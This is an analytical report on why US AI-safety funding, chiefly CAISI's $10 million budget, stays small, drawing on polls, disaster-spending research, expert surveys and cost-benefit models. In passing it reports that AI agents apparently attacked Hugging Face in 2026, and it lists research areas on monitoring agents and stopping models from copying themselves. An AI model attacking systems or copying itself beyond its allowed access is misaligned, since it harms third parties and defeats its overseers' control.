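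The exit poll also asked voters for their most important issue. CNN's figures, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), were 39% for the economy, 32% for democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for health care, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for crime. These add up to 100%, so AI apparently wasn't an option. A separate AP survey of about 80,000 voters found that most put the economy or the state of democracy first, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

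Data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, well below the leading issues. Nearly nine in ten said the same of the cost of living, and about as many said it of government corruption. Voters rated each issue separately and did not have to choose between them, so 56% does not necessarily mean high salience.

Opposition to data centres also comes mostly from concerns other than AI safety. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and some of that distrust has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

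In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. This is weak evidence that the race framing hasn't persuaded them, since voters who feared falling behind China would presumably want data centres built. But someone can want the country to build data centres and still not want to live beside one.

None of these questions mentions China or a sum of money for AI safety. A survey experiment could test race framing more directly. It would tell a random half of respondents that a rival country was catching up, then ask everyone whether CAISI should get $10 million or $100 million. If race framing lowers support for safety spending, the half told about the rival should choose the smaller sum more often.

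### Salience after the incidents

Gallup's July survey is a good baseline because it ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The share of respondents naming computers or technology was under 0.5% in July and 1% in August, September and October.

Because Gallup rounds its figures, the rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one and a half percentage points. The share had also been 1% in April, before any of the incidents. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 1% is about ten people, and a change from four to ten could easily be due to chance. A small rise is still possible, but the survey would have detected a jump to 5%.

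Some people alarmed by the incidents may have given answers that Gallup put in another category, such as national security. The October survey probably ended before the PHP shutdowns of 21–22 October, if it kept to a similar schedule. Those shutdowns affected ordinary people much more directly than a break-in at a company most voters had never heard of. The exit poll came after the shutdowns, but its question about data centres comes with no earlier figure for comparison.

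The events of July and September are a poor test of whether alarmed voters lead to more spending. Legislators and officials reacted to them, but Gallup's polling shows no sign that many voters were alarmed.

In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of US adults on 6–12 July, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A politician could see this as an opportunity, but it also means that voters are not used to crediting either party for work on AI.

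### How voters respond to disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. It also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of damage.

Their data cover almost every county in the United States for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They took federal spending figures from Census Bureau records and sorted them by programme. Relief was mostly payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. Damage figures came from a database of events such as storms, floods, fires and earthquakes that each caused at least $50,000 of damage.

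Between 1985 and 2004, these disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for each dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to 1 cent by 2004. The 2004 figure is 5 cents if it includes the firefighting grants introduced after the 11 September attacks, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra think the shift towards terrorism explains why spending on natural hazards fell, which gives some support to the view that governments spend more on threats from an enemy.

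To estimate how voters responded, they fitted an equation of this form:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county effect accounts for anything that stays the same in a county, such as its usual politics or its position on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for national conditions, such as a recession. The estimates therefore depend on whether a county moved towards the president's party, relative to the rest of the country, when it got more money than usual. The model uses the logarithms of damage and spending in dollars per person over the three years before the election, so a rise from $1 to $10 counts for much more than a rise from $101 to $110.

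Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on vote share, and the estimate was slightly negative.

Healy and Malhotra then tested several possible reasons:

- **Credit going to the wrong president.** Preparedness might pay off only after the president who funded it has left office. But voters didn't reward projects that started and finished within one term either.
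- **Short memories.** Voters might notice only what happens just before an election. But spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years.
- **Projects too small to notice.** Larger preparedness projects earned no more votes than small ones.
- **Personal payments.** Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris.

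The last test is the clearest, but it can't fully explain the result for preparedness. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending if more of it went to them. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters never hear about preparedness.

### Where the $15 estimate comes from

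The estimate of $15 comes from a second equation, which relates each county's damage to its preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million, and each extra dollar saved $7.37 in a single four-year cycle.

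Preparedness work continues to prevent damage in later cycles, but less each time. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6% of its value a year and discounted future savings by 4% a year, so the savings in each cycle are worth about two-thirds of those in the cycle before. The savings across all cycles add up to about $15 for each $1 spent. By this estimate, spending another $1 per person in 2000, or $291 million in total, would have left the country about $4 billion better off.

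The estimate is imprecise. Healy and Malhotra's margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The estimate is also an average over all past projects, and governments tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably save less. Counties often get preparedness money after a bad disaster, and the following years tend to be milder anyway, which makes the money look more effective than it was. To account for this, Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier damage, which reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth.

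### Support for prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are interested "only in the cure". Others have challenged that conclusion.

Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults online in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. Asked whether prevention or relief should have priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The samples were not random, but the researchers weighted the answers to resemble the population.

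They also ran a voting experiment in which each respondent rated a governor seeking re-election in four situations, with and without more spending on prevention and with and without more spending on relief. The increases came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Extra spending on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as extra relief spending did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

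People may be more generous in surveys than in voting booths, so the researchers also looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of legislature-referred measures on all topics. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the results suggest that voters will pay for it when asked.

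Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparation. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), people who opposed spending on preparedness tended to lack information about its advantages, and personal experience of a disaster made little difference.

The governor experiment doesn't contradict Healy and Malhotra's results, because its participants were told what the governor spent and what it cost. Most voters know less than that about real preparedness spending.

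### From floods to AI

Healy and Malhotra's method won't work for AI safety because it depends on some counties getting more money than others, and CAISI's work protects every county equally. No one can calculate a return like their estimate of $15 per dollar spent on disaster preparedness, because AI safety has nothing comparable to the damage records they used, which cover thousands of counties over two decades.

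The finding that voters reward personal payments is more useful. A public testing centre doesn't pay voters directly, so if they treat AI as they treat floods, politicians will win few votes by funding one. After a serious AI accident, voters would probably reward payments to the victims, which would give politicians more reason to provide those than to expand testing. Congress's response to COVID-19 followed a similar pattern.

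The response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a more hopeful example. The next year, after years of warnings about weak levees in the state's Central Valley, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control to prevent a disaster they had only seen happen elsewhere. The ballot argument for the measure cited Katrina, and 64% of voters approved it. In Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect, 67% did.

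Concern about flood protection faded quickly even in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true fall may have been smaller. Katrina was also exceptional. Across all the disasters in Healy and Malhotra's data, more damage did not lead to significantly more preparedness spending.

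AI safety is also harder to explain to voters than flood control. Gilens and his colleagues asked about disasters "related to weather or disease", which people know well, and most voters understand what a levee does. Someone who strongly supports preventing floods may have no view on whether testing AI models prevents anything. If Bechtel and Mannino are right that information matters more than experience, a clear case of testers catching a dangerous flaw before release might do more for CAISI's budget than another accident would.

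### What officials think voters want

The idea that officials misjudge voters' support for prevention is based partly on research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, summarized in The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. The researchers told people how much their state spent on disaster preparedness and on relief, and on average people wanted it to spend about six times as much on each.

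Congressional staff seem to have judged voters' interest in AI fairly accurately. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff in April which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Two months later, 4% of voters in Echelon's survey named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues.

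Showing legislators the polls might raise spending on flood prevention, but it is less likely to raise spending on AI safety, because the polls would mostly confirm what staff already believe. Advocates would have to show that voters would reward safety spending if they knew about it, and polls of how many people name AI as a top issue don't measure that.

The survey asked staff about voters, so it doesn't show whether the staff themselves think AI is dangerous or think CAISI should get more money. They could be very worried about AI and still think it won't decide an election.

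Politicians did react to AI when it affected voters locally. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026, as opposition to data centres grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new ones. He still lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. In November voters across the country approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres.

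Public opinion about AI can change policy quickly, but the policies it produced were limits on building data centres, which need little public money. A politician who wants credit for acting on AI can oppose a data centre that voters can see, whereas funding a testing laboratory in Maryland costs money and gives the politician nothing to show them.

### Whether opinion moves money

These polls can't show that a change in opinion would change a budget. Healy and Malhotra come closer, because they studied both where disaster money went and how people voted. Counties that had given the president's party one percentage point more of the vote at the last election got about 1.8% more relief. Preparedness money didn't follow this pattern. Politics therefore seems to affect how presidents distribute relief, but this doesn't show what determines the total, or that voters' indifference keeps preparedness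 spending low.

People also often learn what to worry about from leaders they trust, so a president who talked about AI accidents every week would probably raise the share of people who name AI in Gallup's survey. If spending then rose, a poll would make it look as though voters had demanded it. But Republican voters did not simply follow President Trump on data centres. In the August survey, 52% of them opposed having one nearby, even though he strongly supported data centres.

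Many programmes with large budgets also get little attention from voters. In Navigator's May survey, 0% of likely voters chose vaccines and disease prevention as the top priority for Congress, slightly fewer than chose AI. Yet the CDC, whose main job is preventing disease, had a budget of about $9.3 billion in fiscal 2023. If voters' attention set budgets, the CDC's would be far smaller. The CDC has an established base of funding, and clinics and state health departments rely on its money. Voters' lack of attention may explain why nobody has to defend CAISI's $10 million, but it can't explain why the figure is so low.

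Officials also sometimes ask for more money without pressure from voters, as the White House did for CAISI in April 2026. Low public attention could still affect what Congress does with that request, since a member who cuts the increase to fund something else has little reason to expect voters to notice.

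## Would more money help?

If AI safety budgets are small mainly because of doubt about what extra money would buy, we would expect researchers to struggle to name useful projects and public programmes to have trouble spending their current budgets. A field's absorptive capacity is how much it can spend well in a year with the people and projects it has.

### What researchers think $10 million would do

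*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers directly whether more money would help. It divided technical work on making AI reliable and secure into 105 areas and invited 515 people, most of whom had written the main papers in each area, to rate the areas they knew well. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated about five areas each. Of the 43 who described their background, about half worked in universities and only one mainly in government.

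Respondents rated areas on importance and tractability, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years, or half of CAISI's appropriation each year, would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and his colleagues counted an area as promising if it averaged at least 4 on both.

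| Area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 | Yes |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 | Yes |
| Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | Yes |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 | Yes |
| Safety when many agents interact | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 | No |
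| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 | No |
| Securing the software supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 | No |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 | No |
| Controlling who can access a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 | No |

The published list has 15 promising areas, but two average below 4 on tractability, which leaves 13. Most of these involve testing or monitoring models, which is CAISI's job. Giving each of the 13 its $10 million would cost $65 million a year, or six and a half times CAISI's appropriation. The real figure could be lower, because charities and companies already pay for some of this work and the 13 programmes would compete for the same researchers.

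Most of the areas that scored high on importance and low on tractability involve security. Their low tractability scores may mean only that $10 million is too little. O'Brien and his colleagues infer that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years, which governments are better placed to fund than charities are, but they didn't ask respondents what $100 million would achieve. For example, a small grant programme would probably not have fixed the weak isolation between the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

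Some of the survey's scores come from very few people. Cyber testing passed with a tractability score of 4.25 from four people, and if one of them had scored it two points lower, it would have failed with 3.75. Respondents were also judging their own fields, so some had an interest in saying that more money would help. Of the 53 respondents, 52 named at least one area as both important and tractable. But self-interest should also have raised the scores for access control and supply chains, and the people who know those subjects gave them low scores. This makes the high scores for testing more credible, although they are the opinions of a few dozen people, collected before the incidents of 2026.

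### Applications and awards

Researchers have proposed far more AI safety work than two British grant schemes have funded. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend and stay under human control. Its first round was open for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to The Alignment Project's *How to apply*. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An earlier scheme, for protecting public services and infrastructure from AI failures, drew over 300 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 82 and funded 20 with up to £200,000 each, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

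Both schemes funded about 7% of applicants. The US National Science Foundation typically funded more than a quarter of proposals in the early 2020s, so competition for AI safety money in Britain was unusually strong. But a low success rate doesn't prove that good projects went unfunded, because a new fund attracts people who relabel their existing work.

The shortlists are a better guide, since they include only proposals that had passed a review of their relevance, feasibility and team. The Alignment Project says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round, an average of about £450,000 a project. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that average would have cost about £18 million, and funding the 62 shortlisted projects that missed out in the earlier scheme would have cost up to £12 million. The total of about £30 million ($41 million) is four times what CAISI gets in a year.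 It is an upper limit, because some of those proposals failed on quality at the next stage. Some of the earlier scheme's work also falls outside the strict definition of AI safety, such as a study of privacy risks from wearable devices.

Only part of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities are also partners. A government can therefore add to its safety budget by persuading others to contribute, but here the partners include companies whose products the research is meant to make safer.

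The American evidence is weaker. The National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research in 2023, which Shulman and Thornley call promising in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* That is twice CAISI's yearly appropriation, but we can't tell from the amount how many good proposals the foundation turned down.

Unspent money at the end of the year would be a clear sign that a programme had as much as it could use, but there is little public evidence on whether programmes have money left over. NIST recorded $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 that probably came from CAISI's $10 million modernization award. The fund behind the award pays in stages as a project reaches agreed milestones, so the low figure may reflect the fund's rules more than any difficulty CAISI had in spending the money.

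### Hiring

A testing centre spends most of its money through its own staff, so how much it can spend depends on how fast it can hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. He also said that the government struggles to recruit people who can test advanced models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which are limited periods of government work.

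Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. A larger appropriation wouldn't close this gap by itself, because the pay rules set the limit. Extra money can still help indirectly by paying for computing, which makes a government job more attractive to researchers, and for contracts with outside testers whose salaries the government doesn't set. Agencies can also recruit people for short tours of duty, so that they accept the lower pay only temporarily. But these staff leave just as they become useful, and some will be testing the products of a company they hope to work for next.

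Britain has had the same problem, but AISI still built a technical staff of more than 100 in about three years. Transformer's budget and headcount figures imply that AISI spends almost twice as much per employee as CAISI. Some of that goes on grants and computing, and we can't tell how much goes on pay.

The White House request for fiscal 2027 implies something similar. It included $16.1 million and 34 new posts for AI at NIST, or about $474,000 a post. That is more than twice the highest ordinary salary, so NIST was evidently planning to spend much of the money on things other than staff time.

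### What the spending has bought

It is harder to show that any of this money has made people safer. The number of models AISI has tested measures only effort, and most of the 60 alignment projects are too recent to judge.

Some newer research suggests that money might soon make up for part of the shortage of trained staff. In August 2026 Anthropic published work on automated alignment researchers, AI models that do part of the research on keeping AI systems under control. If the method holds up, a government could buy more research by paying for computing time, and its safety budget could grow faster than the supply of trained staff.

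The main objection to this approach is that it mitigates only known failures. An automated researcher needs a problem that somebody has already described and a way to measure whether a fix has worked. The failures that worry people most may be ones that nobody has thought to measure. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues said that researchers may be able to detect a hidden ability they already suspect, but that an unexpected one would be much harder to find. Automated research could therefore make safety money more productive without necessarily reducing the worst risks.

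Experts also disagree about where the money should go. The survey's respondents put theoretical work on how models learn near the bottom, including research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Yet one of the three projects the AI Security Institute chose to describe in detail is about an optimizer. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing one whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make training more predictable. We would expect such a choice from a fund that backs risky projects alongside safer ones, though an official could take it as proof that the field doesn't know what works. The survey's test also counts against theory because it is based on progress within two years, and O'Brien and his colleagues acknowledge that this puts slow research at a disadvantage.

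### What reducing the risk would be worth

Several economists and philosophers have asked how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. They all have to assume how much a given amount of spending would reduce it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His model has a single chance of human extinction, 1% in the baseline, at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and further spending would remove progressively less. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

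Because nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), a Stanford article about the work. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

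The runs that ended at zero are the interesting ones for anyone who doubts that money helps. In the model, spending nothing is right when

E × T × W < 1.

Here E is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the value of removing all that risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money worked only a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. Jones had no data on E and drew it evenly from 0 to 99%.

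The large percentages are also hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. If removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, then removing half of it is worth 0.3 but costs a whole year's GDP. The formula gives a benefit of 3 instead of 0.3 because it multiplies the benefit by ten years of spending, apparently without doing the same to the cost. The baseline result has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. These figures come from the draft of March 2025, but Jones was still giving an average of about 8% in January 2026. His headline numbers are therefore weak support for spending 1% of GDP.

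Shulman and Thornley use simpler arithmetic and more cautious figures. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, whether from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They propose precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume these would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value they found, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Assuming the country pays everything now and benefits only after ten years, they discount that at 7% a year to $646 billion. The benefit still exceeds the cost, even without counting any benefit to other countries.

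To defend the 0.1 points, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, differing in whatever we are unsure about, and suggest that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think the true figure is nearer five. But they defend the package as a whole, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of it. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. They don't show that the AI spending would achieve this, and they describe the estimates of AI risk as the most speculative of the three.

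Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for very fast economic growth. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and a moderately high dislike of risk, the answer is about 0.28%. (Their text prints 0.0028%, but the table it describes gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With a somewhat lower dislike of risk, the answer rises to 45%. This is because welfare eventually almost stops rising with wealth in the first case but keeps rising in the second, so a rich enough future can justify a very large risk of extinction. They prefer the first case because it fits most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their tolerable risks measure how bad the danger is, but even a society willing to pay a great deal to remove it may not be able to do so by spending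 more.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler approach is to leave effectiveness open and ask how well the money would have to work. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now values preventing one death at $14.2 million. The figure reflects what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their own risk. With 340 million Americans, a programme costing $100 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of everyone dying by

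$100 million / (340 million × $14.2 million) ≈ 1 in 48 million.

At $100 million a year, each American would pay 29 cents for a reduction in risk worth 29 cents. Whether the money can reduce the risk that much depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Yearly chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk $100 million a year must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (about 1% over a decade) | 0.002% |
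| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 21% |
| 1 in 100 million | More than all of it |

Someone who accepts Jones's baseline risk of 1% over a decade would need the programme to remove only a fifty-thousandth of that risk. Taken literally, Jones's curve implies that $100 million a year would cut the risk by about 1 in 90 million, which isn't quite enough. But the curve spreads its effect over trillions of dollars, so the first $100 million does hardly more good per dollar than the next trillion. In practice a government would start with the most useful tests, so the first sums would probably achieve far more than later ones.

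The calculation also works for smaller disasters. An accident that killed 10,000 Americans would cost $142 billion at the official value, so $100 million a year would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such an accident by about 1 in 1,400. That is a much larger reduction than 1 in 48 million, but it would be easier for an official to assess because accidents of that size have happened in other industries.

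### Why the sums rarely persuade budget officials

An official has no way to tell whether $100 million would cut the risk by 1 in 48 million, which would make the programme a bargain, or by 1 in 48 billion, which would make it a waste. No test result or accident record could distinguish the two. Almost any programme with a remote connection to human survival can also claim a reduction that small, so an official who accepted the argument for AI would have to consider it for those programmes too.

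US agencies put a dollar value on a life mainly to justify regulations and some investments, such as safer roads. Congress doesn't need that kind of justification to appropriate money. Appropriators divide a fixed total, and preventing deaths doesn't give them more revenue to divide. They want to know which programme would lose money if CAISI gained it, and value-of-life calculations don't show that.

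Citing such large totals may even do harm. A figure of $310 billion a year is 31,000 times CAISI's appropriation, and no field with a few thousand specialists could spend it well. An official who hears it may dismiss the whole subject, thinking its advocates don't understand budgets. The discussion in Congress in July was about staff and workload. Jay Obernolte, who had proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, spoke of the resources the centre would need for its mission, Kratsios answered by talking about recruitment, and neither mentioned the value of a life.

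### Does doubt explain the level or the pace?

Doubt about whether money would help doesn't explain why CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million. The White House asked for more in April, which it would have had little reason to do if officials were holding back because nobody knew how to spend it. AISI already runs on about $88 million a year, close to Obernolte's figure. Doubt can justify waiting only while somebody is producing better evidence. Congress funded missile defence despite such doubt.

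Doubt does have some influence on the pace. It gave Obernolte a reason to withdraw his amendment in June, and there is a limit to how fast CAISI could grow. At the $474,000 a post implied by NIST's request, $100 million would pay for about 210 posts, roughly twice the technical staff that AISI built in three years. CAISI would also be recruiting from the same small group of people under tighter pay rules. Raising its budget to $100 million in a single year would probably leave money unspent or send it to contractors that CAISI had no time to vet. The 34 posts in the White House request would be a far easier first step.
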